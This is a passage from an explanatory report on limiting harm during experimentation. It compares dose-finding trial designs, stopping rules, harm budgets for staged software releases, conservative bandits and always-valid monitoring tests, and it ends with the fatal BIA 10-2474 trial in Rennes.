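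Random choice seems to add little in trials of this size. In *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Kojima (2022) added Thompson sampling to BOIN and simulated 10,000 trials in each of six scenarios, again with 36 patients and a 30% target. On average, plain BOIN found the MTD in 52% of trials and the Thompson version in 42%. When the highest of the six doses was the right one, the rates were 49% and 17%, because random draws kept sending patients back to lower doses. The Thompson version put slightly fewer patients above the MTD, 5.4 per trial instead of 6.3. But a version that used the posterior average, with no random draws, achieved more than half of that reduction (to 5.8) and was as accurate as BOIN. Patients' outcomes in a small trial already vary enough to move the dose around without added randomness.

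### SEEDA and the doses it admits

Shen and colleagues instead designed their algorithm, SEEDA, to help as many patients as possible while keeping average toxicity within the limit described earlier. A trial can meet that limit and still give some patients serious overdoses. With a limit of 35%, a trial could give a third of its patients a dose with a 60% DLT rate and the rest a dose with a 20% rate, for an average of 33%.

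They therefore also bound the expected number of patients who get a dose above the limit. The bound has the form

t₁ + (number of unsafe doses) / (2ε²)

where t₁ is the number of patients the algorithm needs before it can reliably rule out unsafe doses, and ε is a margin that depends on how close the doses are to the limit. The number of patients in the trial doesn't appear, so in principle unsafe treatment stops growing however long the algorithm runs. That is a stronger promise than a logarithmic bound. But with two unsafe doses and ε at 0.1, the second term alone is 100 patients, which again exceeds a whole phase I trial. The bound is also constant only if the accepted chance of error, δ, stays fixed. To keep the loss of benefit small in long trials, Shen and colleagues let δ shrink in proportion to 1/n, and t₁ then grows with log(n).

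SEEDA starts by giving every dose once, which no phase I protocol would allow. In the paper's main example, the two highest doses have DLT rates of 45% and 60%. Even with one patient on each, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them has a DLT before the algorithm has used any results to choose a dose.

After that, SEEDA picks from an admissible set. Like CRM, it uses a toxicity curve with one parameter, a, and a larger a means a less toxic drug. A dose is admissible if its DLT rate is within the limit when a equals the current estimate *plus* a margin of error. SEEDA therefore assumes that the drug is as mild as the data allow. This contradicts Shen and colleagues' description of the set as the doses that satisfy the limit with high confidence.

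The earlier CRM skeleton illustrates the difference. It guessed DLT rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% for the four doses, and the limit is 30%. Suppose the estimate of *a* is 1 and the margin is 0.6. At the optimistic end of the range, where *a* is 1.6, the highest dose has a DLT rate of 28%, so all four doses are admissible. At the pessimistic end, where *a* is 0.4, even the lowest dose has a rate of 40%, so none is admissible. The paper's proofs fit the optimistic reading, because they show that SEEDA rarely excludes a safe dose but reliably excludes the unsafe ones only after enough patients.

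So SEEDA's set includes every dose that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe, while SafeOpt and SafeBAI include only doses that their assumptions and data have shown to be safe. SEEDA removes doses from a large set rather than adding them to a small one, and the evidence for removing a dose comes from patients who take it. The bank's equivalent would be to let its assistant grant postponements of any length until enough customers had missed payments to rule some lengths out.

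In the main example, the six doses had DLT rates of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%, and the limit was 35%. The drug worked equally well from dose 3 upwards, so dose 3 was the best choice. Shen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials, each far larger than a phase I trial. The main text gives 300 cohorts of three, but the supplement gives a figure of 100 for the same results. SEEDA chose dose 3 in 47% of trials and dose 4 in another 47%. A second version, which assumed that the benefit levels off, chose dose 3 in 87%. The two unsafe doses were given to 17% of patients with SEEDA, 16% with the second version, 23% with 3+3 and 46% with a Thompson sampler based only on benefit.

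CRM's figure was 63%, but this is misleading because the comparison counted choices of dose 5 as safety violations. CRM is designed to select the dose with a toxicity rate closest to 35%, and dose 5, at 45%, is closer than the dose at 20%, so dose 5 was the correct choice by CRM's definition.

### Patients who differ in sensitivity

All these designs treat patients as interchangeable. Suppose a dose has a 20% DLT rate in four fifths of patients and a 60% rate in the other fifth. The overall rate is 28%, so a trial with a 30% target would stay at that dose, and most of the sensitive patients who received it would be harmed.

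In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) present the SAFE-T algorithm. It estimates a separate toxicity curve for each group of patients, such as men and women, but lets results from one group inform the estimates for others. They say that an algorithm that starts by trying every dose "cannot be used in practice", and cite SEEDA's paper as an example. SAFE-T gives the first few patients the lowest dose and never skips an untried dose. It first uses some patients to find out which doses are safe, then looks for the most effective of those doses.

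SAFE-T defines its admissible set pessimistically, including a dose for a group only if the estimated toxicity plus a multiple of its uncertainty is within the limit. To keep the chance of any unsafe dose in the trial below 5%, the algorithm divides that 5% among the patients. With 48 patients after the opening three, each dose needs about a 99.9% probability of being safe, or roughly three standard deviations of margin. The same division would turn EWOC into a near-ban. If no dose qualifies, SAFE-T still gives the lowest dose to a set number of patients before stopping the trial, because otherwise the trial might stop almost at once.

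The researchers tested SAFE-T in 18 scenarios with 51 patients in two equal groups, running 100 trials of each. They compared it with 3+3, CRM and C3T, an earlier algorithm for mixed populations. In 16 scenarios, SAFE-T had the fewest unsafe treatments or about as few as the best rival, and it did equally well at choosing the final dose. In a further test with 201 patients and varying group sizes, 3+3 and CRM gave many more unsafe doses to the sensitive group than to the other group, while SAFE-T kept the rate low in both.

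SAFE-T's guarantee did not always hold. Chien and colleagues also let it choose from a continuous range of doses in four scenarios. In two of these, more than a fifth of the treatments in at least one group were above the limit. The proof assumes that the true toxicity curves fit the model's starting assumptions, but the researchers built scenarios in which they did not. In practice, nobody would know whether a drug fitted those assumptions.

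Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021) go further in *ESCADA*, an algorithm that adjusts the dose to the individual. They apply it to the insulin that people with type 1 diabetes take before meals. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low and too little leaves it too high, so blood sugar has a lower and an upper limit, with a target between them. Lowering the dose is usually the safe choice in a cancer trial, but it isn't automatically safe here.

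Like SafeOpt, ESCADA starts from known safe doses and relies on the response changing smoothly with dose. Suppose blood sugar has to stay between 70 and 180, a dose of 4 units keeps it somewhere from 110 to 150, and each extra unit changes it by at most 20. The lower limit leaves room for two more units and the upper limit for one and a half, so the next dose can be at most 5.5 units. More insulin should only lower blood sugar, but the rule doesn't use that fact, so the upper limit still restricts the increase. Within the safe range, ESCADA looks for doses that could plausibly hit the target and picks the one whose estimated result is closest to it. If there are none, it tries the safe dose whose effect is most uncertain.

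Demirel and colleagues prove that every dose is safe with high probability, but the proof requires very wide margins. Its formula gives a margin of more than 200 standard deviations by the tenth meal, assuming a 5% chance of error and γ = 1, where γ measures how much the data can reveal. Margins that wide make it impossible to choose useful doses, so a working version has to use narrower ones, which the proof doesn't cover.

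### Weighing benefit against harm

A designer can also drop the hard limit and subtract harm from benefit. In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) run two Thompson samplers, one for how well each dose works and one for how safe it is. For each patient, they draw a score for each dose from both samplers, combine the two scores with a weight w, and favour the dose with the highest total. The method is meant for use after the MTD search, when investigators already have some safety data and are comparing several doses with a placebo. Because it has no MTD or set of forbidden doses, the researchers measure safety regret, which is the total shortfall in safety compared with always choosing the safest option for each patient.

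In 1,000 simulated trials, each with 200 participants, three doses and a placebo, a Thompson sampler that optimized only for benefit had more safety regret than assigning people at random in equal numbers. It quickly learned that the highest dose worked best and gave most people that dose, which was also the least safe. The combined method had the lowest safety regret of the three but gave up some benefit.

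The algorithm doesn't stop using bad options altogether. Kanrar and colleagues recommend that every option keep at least a 10% chance of being chosen, so that the final statistical comparison stays valid. If the first 24 of 200 participants are assigned at random, even the worst of four options would get about 24 people over the whole trial. A trial needs those people to measure the difference between doses, even though they receive a worse option.

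The weight given to benefit relative to safety deserves more attention than the algorithm. Kanrar and colleagues reran a trial of 654 people with alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss, using estimates of the outcomes those people would have had on other doses. The third of the five active doses scored 0.31 for benefit and −0.11 for safety, and the highest scored 0.44 and −0.30. With equal weights, the third dose scores best overall, and it was the dose approved for use. But if the weight on benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the highest dose scores best, and the trial data can't determine which weight is right.

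### A dosing policy learned from simulated trials

Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, uses a neural network as the dosing rule. (This is not the Yuan who helped invent BOIN.) The network is a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. After each cohort, its input is how many patients have taken each dose and how many had a DLT, and its output is whether to go up, stay or go down. Yuan trained it on simulated trials. A correct final choice added one point, a wrong one subtracted one, and each DLT subtracted 0.05, so the difference between a right and a wrong choice equaled the penalty for 40 DLTs.

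Yuan tested the policy on 5,000 new simulated trials with four to ten doses, six patients per dose, and a target of 25% or 30%. The ranges in the table cover results for two training speeds, each averaged over five training runs.

| Design | Right dose chosen | Patients at the MTD | Patients above the MTD | DLTs per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, with DLT penalty | 56.1–56.8% | 32.3% | 16.0% | 6.5–7.0 |
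| Learned policy, no penalty | 59.5–60.5% | 35.2–37.7% | 28.7–32.4% | 9.1–9.8 |
| BOIN | 58.8% | 38.1% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| CRM | 59.6% | 38.7% | 26.7% | 8.4 |

The penalty roughly halved the share of patients above the MTD, but it also reduced the share at the MTD. About 52% of patients received a dose below the MTD, compared with 36% under BOIN. In a cancer trial, those patients may lose their chance of a response. The penalised policy also stopped 2% to 3.5% of trials even though an acceptable dose existed, compared with 0.8% for BOIN and CRM.

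All of this caution came from a small penalty, and the policy has no separate overdose rule. Its behaviour also depended on the random starting point of training. With the faster training speed, accuracy varied from about 54% to 58% between runs that differed only in that starting point, a wider range than the accuracy gap between the average penalised policy and CRM. Yuan doesn't claim that the policy beats the standard designs.

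### The price of fewer overdoses

Aziz and colleagues' Thompson sampler with an admissible set and Yuan's penalised policy have almost nothing in common mathematically, but both treated 16% of patients above the MTD, compared with 27% for CRM. Both were also about two to four percentage points less accurate than CRM and treated five or six percentage points fewer of their patients at the MTD.

Some of this agreement is probably coincidence, but it gives a rough idea of the trade-off. By Aziz and colleagues' figures, switching from CRM to the more cautious design in 100 trials would spare about 375 patients an overdose and lead to two more wrong recommendations. Those two errors could still matter more, because a recommended dose is used in larger trials and perhaps for everyone who takes the drug. If that dose is too high, later patients suffer the side effects that patients in the early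 trials avoided.

Neither comparison included EWOC, which makes a similar trade, so these results don't show that bandit methods handle the trade better than medicine's own cautious designs. Comparing a cautious new method with CRM shows that caution has an effect. To show that the new method is better, the researchers would have to set EWOC to allow the same number of overdoses and see which method found the MTD more often.

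CRM's results vary suspiciously with who runs it. It was among the most accurate designs for Aziz and colleagues and for Yuan, but Chien and colleagues found its performance "quite poor", partly because they scored it on mixed populations it wasn't built for. In one of Shen and colleagues' further tests, CRM recommended a dose with a 60% DLT rate in every trial, although the limit was 35% and a dose with a 30% rate was available. A correctly working CRM would have moved to a lower dose after so many DLTs, so they probably set it up wrongly. Their results for 3+3 also repeat the same figures, to two decimal places, in tests with quite different DLT rates, which independent simulations would not produce. Their finding that SEEDA beats the standard designs therefore deserves little weight, even if the results for SEEDA itself are sound.

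Details unrelated to dosing can matter just as much. Yuan found that changing how the final analysis breaks ties between doses accounted for most of a ten-point gain in accuracy, more than the gap between any two designs in the table.

Simulations run by a method's inventors are most convincing when the results are unfavourable to the method. Kojima had good reason to want Thompson sampling to improve BOIN, but reported that the plain version never did. Kanrar and colleagues say that their safer method needs longer trials than ordinary randomisation. Favourable results show that a method can work when reality resembles the chosen scenarios, which is enough to justify further testing. Ranking the designs would require people with no stake in the result to choose the scenarios, and supporters of each design to configure it.

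## Putting a ceiling on total harm

A limit on harm at each step can't cap total harm if the number of steps keeps growing. At a 30% DLT rate, a trial of 30 patients can expect about 9 DLTs, but a system that caused harm at the same rate would do so about 300,000 times in a million interactions. The total also grows under much stricter limits. With a 1% chance of a violation each round, Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit on each person's cost still allows about 100 violations in 10,000 rounds. To expect only 9 harm events in a million interactions, a developer would need a harm rate of 9 in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take about 333,000 interactions without a harm event.

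Phase I trials limit total harm mainly by being small. The FDA's *Expansion Cohorts* (2022), guidance for drug companies, puts their expected size at 20 to 80 participants. But some cancer trials now go straight from the dose search to larger groups of patients, called expansion cohorts, and have enrolled from a few hundred to more than 1,000 people. The FDA wants sponsors to decide in advance how much toxicity will stop each cohort, and to have an independent committee review serious side effects as they happen.

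Investigators can easily enrol patients faster than evidence about a dose's safety comes in. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* describes a liver cancer trial in which none of the first 12 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators declared the highest dose the maximum tolerated dose and planned to enrol 31 more patients on it. Two of these patients had a dangerous fall in platelets, but by the time the investigators noticed the problem, 16 patients had started treatment.

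### Stopping a trial for toxicity

A stopping boundary says how many DLTs will end a trial or a cohort. Song and Ivanova (2015), in *Enrollment and stopping rules for managing toxicity requiring long follow-up*, give one for a group of 30 patients in which investigators accept a DLT rate of 20%:

| Patients followed up | Stop if DLTs are at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–6 | 4 |
| 7–8 | 5 |
| 9–11 | 6 |
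| 12–14 | 7 |
| 15–18 | 8 |
| 19–21 | 9 |
| 22–24 | 10 |
| 25–28 | 11 |
| 29–30 | 12 |

The boundary stops the trial when the results would be very unlikely if the true rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) were 20%. At that rate, all of the first three patients would have a DLT only 0.8% of the time, so the trial stops if they do. Three DLTs among the first four patients aren't enough to stop it, because three or more would occur 2.7% of the time.

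The threshold is about 1.6%, well below the usual 5%, because the investigators look at the data after every patient. If they used 5% at every look, the chance of stopping a trial of an acceptable drug at some point would be nearly 14%. The lower threshold reduces that chance to 5%.

If the true DLT rate is 40%, the boundary stops the trial about 70% of the time and reduces the average number of DLTs from 12 to fewer than 8. It also caps the total, because the trial ends no later than the twelfth DLT, however toxic the drug is.

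This ceiling holds only if the investigators know each patient's outcome before the next one joins. With 12 weeks of follow-up, treating 30 patients one at a time would take about seven years. Song and Ivanova therefore add an enrolment rule that assumes every patient still in follow-up will have a DLT. Three patients can join at the start. If none of them has a DLT, five more can join at once, because the boundary for eight patients is five DLTs.

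Investigators who want a faster trial can choose to accept up to M extra DLTs in the worst case, which raises the ceiling from 12 to 12 + M. If M is 5, eight patients can start together. In simulations, this added at most one DLT on average when the true rate was 60% or lower.

Other trials use a Bayesian boundary, which applies the rule for removing a dose to a whole treatment group. The cut-off probability is usually between 0.80 and 0.95, and *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends using simulations to choose it. In the pancreatic cancer trial *PIONEER-Panc*, the limit on the rate of serious side effects is 30% and the cut-off is 0.80. The investigators check after every ten patients and stop at 5 serious side effects in 10 patients, 8 in 20 or 12 in 30. Less frequent checks weaken the ceiling. A group with 7 serious side effects in its first 20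 patients would continue, and if all of the next ten patients were harmed, the total would reach 17 by the next check.

Separate boundaries for each cohort have the same problem as separate limits for each patient. *Continuous Safety Monitoring in Large Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* reports that investigators usually monitor each expansion cohort on its own, without evaluating the combined results in real time. Under Song and Ivanova's boundary, ten cohorts of 30 could each finish with 11 DLTs, for a total of 110, without any stopping. The paper proposes a single boundary for all cohorts together.

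### A harm budget for software releases

Software companies often give an update to a small share of users and then to more if nothing goes wrong. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, propose a method for choosing the size of each group so that the whole release is unlikely to exceed a harm budget. (This is not the Li who reviewed cancer trial designs.) The company sets a budget, B, which is a negative number, and a tolerance, δ. The release must satisfy

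P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the total effect of the update. For each person who gets the update, the company takes the difference between how that person does and how they would have done without it, and R is the sum of those differences. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the update, so the company estimates it from a randomly chosen control group that keeps the old version.

The method first divides the tolerance among the stages of the release. If stage t has a tolerance of Δ_t, the stages together must satisfy

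(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

An equal split of 5% over five stages gives each stage 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02%. The number of stages can also be unlimited. If δ is 5%, one split that Li and colleagues suggest gives stage t about 3.1% divided by t², so the tenth stage gets about 0.03% and the hundredth about 0.0003%. A system that never stopped learning would therefore have to become more and more cautious, unless its results were good enough to make up for the shrinking tolerance.

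Before each stage, the company chooses the largest group that keeps the chance of passing the budget within that stage's tolerance. To see how this works, suppose the company already knows exactly how people do under the old version. If b is the budget left, written as a positive number, a group of m people is small enough when

b + m × μ ≥ z × √(m² × s² + m × v)

Here μ is the estimated average effect per person, s is the uncertainty in that estimate, v is the variance between people, and z is 2.32 for a tolerance of 1.02%. The uncertainty about the average is multiplied by m² because an error in the average affects everyone in the group in the same direction. The variance between people is multiplied only by m because their differences partly cancel out.

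Suppose the bank sets a budget of 500 euros for letting its assistant answer directly, spread over five stages. Its first guess is that direct answers make no difference on average, with a standard deviation of 2 euros, and individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 4 euros. The formula allows 105 customers in the first stage. The size of the second group depends on how the first one does:

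| Average effect on the first 105 customers | Budget left | Largest second group |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 euro | 605 euros | No limit from the budget |
| No effect | 500 euros | 510 |
| Loss of 1 euro | 395 euros | 190 |
| Loss of 3 euros | 185 euros | 40 |

When the budget sets no limit, the method gives the update to half the users and keeps the other half as the control group.

The budget covers only the net effect. If direct answers gain 900 customers 1 euro each and cost another 100 customers 5 euros each, the net gain is 400 euros and the bank's budget goes up, even though 100 people have lost money. Li and colleagues outline a version in which the company can define cost differently, so it could count only the losses, but they leave the numerical results for later work.

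### How well the budget held

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 5%. They ran 5,000 releases under each of five sets of conditions. In the four sets where the average effect of the update stayed constant, the total passed the budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of releases. This held for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with frequent extreme values, although the formula assumes a normal curve.

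Under the fifth set, the update started out harmless and got worse at every stage. Total harm exceeded the budget in 18.3% of runs, more than three times the tolerance. The method predicts the next stage from the average of the earlier ones, so it underestimates the harm when the effect keeps getting worse. If the first two groups are the same size and the effects are 0 and −1 per person, the method predicts −0.5 for the third group, but the actual effect is −2.

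This matters a lot for online learning, because the system changes between stages and earlier results come from an earlier version. A company could treat each version as a new release with its own harm budget, but then the total harm allowed would grow with each release. At Cursor's rate of one checkpoint every five hours, that would mean about 1,750 releases a year. If each were allowed a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, about 88 of them could do so.

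Li and colleagues also used data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen the group sizes without a formal budget, and their schedule roughly matched one the method produced with a budget of −1,500 and a tolerance of 1%. The new version did at least as well as the old one at every stage, so the release didn't test the ceiling. The researchers also had to simulate individual users from group averages, for privacy reasons.

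In 2015 Song and Ivanova capped the number of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in a trial, using a rule that also decides how many people can join next. Shen and colleagues' SEEDA keeps a trial's average toxicity below a limit with high probability. *SDF-Bayes* (2021) does much the same for drug combinations, with a small margin for error, and *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2020) does it for each subgroup of patients. In a trial with a fixed number of patients, a limit on the average also limits the total, so a 35% limit allows 10 DLTs among 30 patients. In 2023 Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no clinical-trials paper that had imposed a budget for adverse treatment effects, but that is true only if the budget has to be measured against a control group.

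Song and Ivanova's rule requires no predictions, but it can be very slow. Suppose the bank accepts 100 missed payments in total, needs a month to learn each outcome, and counts every pending customer as harmed. It can start with 100 customers. If 1% of each month's customers miss a payment, it can add about 99 in the second month and reach only about 1,100 in a year. Li and colleagues' method could reach far more people after a good start, but only by relying on a prediction that may be wrong.

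### Conservative bandits

A third approach measures the total against what the old system would have achieved. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If μ₀ is the average reward of the old option and α is the share the company can afford to lose, then after every round t the algorithm must satisfy

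μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Suppose the bank's staff solve 70% of the cases passed to them, and the bank sets α at 10%. The expected share of cases solved so far must then be at least 63%. Each case passed to staff adds 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 to a running budget. A direct answer might solve nothing, so at first the algorithm must subtract 0.63 from the budget for each one. It can therefore answer one case directly for every nine it passes to staff.

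Each direct answer uses less of the budget as results come in. Once the data show that direct answers solve at least 60% of cases, each one uses only 0.03, and passing one case to staff adds enough to the budget for two of them. Once the pessimistic estimate passes 63%, direct answers add to the budget. If they actually solve 80% of cases, then under the simplest formula in the paper, with a 5% allowance for error, the bank would pass roughly 900 cases to staff before it could rely on direct answers alone.

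Wu and colleagues prove that this gradual approach loses much less reward than saving up the whole budget before exploring. They also simulated a choice between a default option with an average reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α at 10%, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no safety limit. However, according to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), a related algorithm often stays with the default for a very long time before it starts to explore.

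The constraint doesn't put a fixed ceiling on harm either, because the permitted shortfall grows with the number of customers. The bank could fall 70 solved cases short after 1,000 customers and 70,000 short after a million. To keep the total fixed, it would have to make α inversely proportional to the number of customers. Wu and colleagues call that problem "trivially hard". The algorithm would be allowed only a fixed number of failures, which might be too few to find out whether the new option is better.

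Researchers have also varied what the constraint covers. Wu and colleagues' main algorithm sets a minimum for the expected total reward, so bad luck can still push the actual total below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the minimum to the rewards actually received. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each choice to meet a minimum, so earlier successes can't offset a later failure.

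*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) does use a fixed budget. One group of its strategies divides the budget equally among the options and normally drops an option once that option has lost its share. If the bank had a budget of 100 euros and ten answers to test, it would drop any answer that reached a net loss of about 10 euros. These strategies have a low risk of ruin, but they earn fairly little on average because they drop some good options after an unlucky start.

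### Checking the data at any time

Song and Ivanova could choose their threshold because they knew there would be at most 30 looks. A company that checks a release every hour may not know when it will stop checking. If it applies an ordinary 5% test each time, it will eventually flag even an update that changes nothing.

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe how Uber deals with this. Its system compares users who have a new feature with an equal number who don't, and uses a test that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, α, however often anyone looks. The test raises an alarm when the difference between the groups is larger than

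√( [V × (V + τ) / τ] × [2 log(1/α) + log((V + τ) / V)] )

V is the variance of the measured difference and shrinks as data come in. The company sets τ in advance to reflect how large it expects real differences to be.

Suppose 2% of the bank's customers miss a payment under the old system and 2.7% under the new one. The bank sets α at 5%, and its τ corresponds to typical differences of one percentage point. If the measured rates match the true ones, a single ordinary test would detect the difference with about 3,600 customers in each group, while the always-valid test would need about 8,900. By then the new system would have caused about 62 extra missed payments, compared with about 25 after 3,600 customers.

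A 5% false alarm rate may therefore be too strict for monitoring harm. A higher rate would delay more good updates, but it would also catch harmful ones sooner, so fewer people would be harmed. If the bank accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, it would need about 5,900 customers in each group, and extra missed payments would fall to about 41.

The test also doesn't cap total harm. Smaller differences take so much longer to detect that they do more damage first:

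| Extra harm from the update | Customers in each group before an alarm | Extra harm events by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percentage points | 8,900 | 62 |
| 0.3 percentage points | 51,000 | 150 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 530,000 | 530 |

In Uber's example schedule, the share of users with the new feature rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, one step a day. At 100% there is no control group left, so the comparison can't detect a problem that begins after the last step.

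A test also raises too many false alarms if it treats repeated observations of the same person, such as 50 app opens by one user, as independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues checked this by running a test every hour on a week of real data in which both groups had the same version of the app. The uncorrected test exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms. Three methods of adjusting V for repeated use kept the rate below 5%.

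### After the budget is spent

| Method | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity boundary | Number of DLTs for the number of patients treated | The trial or cohort stops |
| Song and Ivanova's enrolment rule | Number of DLTs if every pending patient has one | Nobody joins until more results arrive |
| Li and colleagues' phased release | Chance that the net effect passes the budget | Nobody new gets the update |
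| Conservative bandit | Shortfall against the old option | The algorithm uses the old option until the budget recovers |
| Survival bandit with a divided budget | Loss from each option | It drops the option, but if none is left it picks the one with the best average |
| Always-valid test | Chance of a false alarm | The developer or the system withdraws the update |

Unlike the other methods, the conservative bandit has a budget that good results refill. This makes sense for revenue, since nine good days can offset a bad one, but it makes less sense for harm to people. Good service from the bank's staff to nine customers doesn't compensate the tenth, who missed a payment because of an experiment. A developer who wants to cap harm events should count them separately and not let good results elsewhere add to the budget.

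A budget that doesn't refill can end the learning too early. In some of Li and colleagues' simulations, the update was harmful at first but improved later. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the release sometimes never reached half the users. Holding back part of the budget for later stages made the release faster overall, because more of the budget was left when the update improved. A company that expected to fix problems during the release could do this, but it would have to set the reserve before knowing whether the fixes would work.

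All of these methods can fail if they measure the wrong thing. *TITE-Safety* (2025) reports that most existing methods for monitoring toxicity record only whether it occurred within a set period, so they miss anything later. A conservative bandit can miscalculate its budget if the old option gets worse. If the bank's staff become overloaded and solve only 60% of cases, each case passed to them falls 0.03 short of the required 0.63, but an algorithm that still uses the old figure of 70% adds 0.07 to its budget. A single rare, very large loss can also exceed the budget many times over before any of these methods can react.

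Song and Ivanova's enrolment rule depends least on predictions, because it assumes that every patient whose outcome is still unknown will have a DLT. But it drops that assumption once a patient's follow-up ends, so it never counts harms that appear later or that nobody reports.

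## Harm that comes late, builds up or goes unrecorded

A trial counts a patient as unharmed if no DLT occurs within a set period, called the observation window. In cancer trials, this window usually covers one cycle of treatment, which *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* puts at three to six weeks. Many harms take longer to appear. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, note that side effects of radiotherapy can appear six months or more after treatment. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, cite an analysis of trials of bortezomib, a cancer drug, in which 54% of the DLTs came after the first cycle.

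A longer observation window catches more harm, but it leaves more outcomes unknown when the next patient arrives. If one patient joins every week and the window is 28 days, three earlier patients are still under observation when the fifth joins. The investigators can pause enrolment until all results are in, or they can choose the next dose from partial data. Pausing can be very slow. Yin and colleagues reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks using partial data and would have taken 162 weeks with full follow-up before each decision.

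### Counting patients in proportion to follow-up

The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, lets CRM use partial data. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* credits it to Cheung and Chappell. A patient who has had a DLT counts fully, while one who hasn't is weighted by the share of the window completed, so 14 days out of 28 gives a weight of one half.

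Suppose six patients have taken the same dose. One has had a DLT, two have finished the 28 days without one, and the other three have reached days 7, 14 and 21 without one. If the investigators treat those three as safe, the DLT rate is 1/6, or 17%. If they leave the three out, the rate is 1/3, or 33%. If they weight each of the three by the fraction of the 28 days completed (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), the three count as 1.5 patients, and the rate is 1/4.5, or 22%.

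TITE-CRM gets a slightly different figure because it works with probabilities. Let p be the chance of a DLT within 28 days. If a DLT is equally likely on any day, the chance of one by day 14 is p/2, and the chance of having none by then is 1 − p/2. Multiplying the probabilities for all six patients gives

p × (1 − p)² × (1 − 0.25p) × (1 − 0.5p) × (1 − 0.75p)

which is largest when p is about 0.23. A real trial would combine this with the skeleton and with results from other doses.

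The choice can change what happens to the next patient. For a 25% target, BOIN's boundaries are 19.7% and 29.8%. Applying them to the three estimates gives three different decisions:

| How the investigators treat pending patients | Estimated DLT rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As safe | 17% | Move up |
| In proportion to follow-up | 23% | Stay |
| As if they had not joined | 33% | Step down |

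The weights are right only if the assumption about when DLTs occur is right. If this drug causes all its DLTs in the last week, the three pending patients have provided no information yet, and the best estimate is 33%. If it causes them all in the first week, all three are already past the risk of a DLT, and the best estimate is 17%.

Investigators who expect uneven timing can change the weights. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial with a one-year window in which the first three months carried half the weight, because the investigators expected about as many early side effects as late ones. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial in which a patient's weight reached 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 weeks and 100% only after a year. Outsiders can rarely check such guesses. Of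 the 61 TITE-CRM trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed, 35 did not report when the DLTs occurred, and only five reported enough for someone else to reproduce the final analysis.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest checking whether a pause could be useful by working out the next dose twice, first as if every pending patient will have a DLT and then as if none will. In the example, the final rate could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, so waiting might change the decision. If three of the six patients had already had DLTs, the rate would be at least 50% whatever happened to the others. The dose would then go down with or without a pause, so a pause could not change the decision.

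Trials can also require a minimum follow-up before anyone gets a higher dose. In CHARIOT, a trial of a new drug with radiotherapy and chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, the investigators had to follow the first three patients for the full 24 weeks. Investigators don't always keep to such rules. The pancreatic cancer trial required two patients to complete nine weeks before the dose went up. When the fifth patient joined, only one had done so, but the investigators raised the dose anyway. Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have added together the shorter follow-up of several patients. That would give the same number of patient-weeks but much less information about harms that appear in week nine.

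### BIA 10-2474

Observation protects people only if investigators act on what they see. In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died after taking BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks the enzyme FAAH, in a trial in Rennes, France. The Portuguese company Bial developed the drug and hoped to use it for nerve pain, and the French company Biotrial ran the trial.

*Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016), by the French medicines agency ANSM, sets out the sequence. From July 2015, groups of eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on a placebo, took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. From October, other groups took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams a day for ten days. The agency heard of no serious side effects. On 6 January 2016, all eight members of the next group started taking either 50 milligrams a day or a placebo.

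On Sunday 10 January, the day of the fifth dose, one volunteer fell ill and went to hospital in the evening. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven their sixth dose. The official inquiry, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), found that staff had not asked how the volunteer was before giving these doses. By then the volunteer had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had got worse in the early morning. Bial and Biotrial stopped the trial later that day. The volunteer died, and the other five people on the drug also went to hospital over the next few days. Four of them had neurological symptoms, and two still had symptoms when they left hospital.

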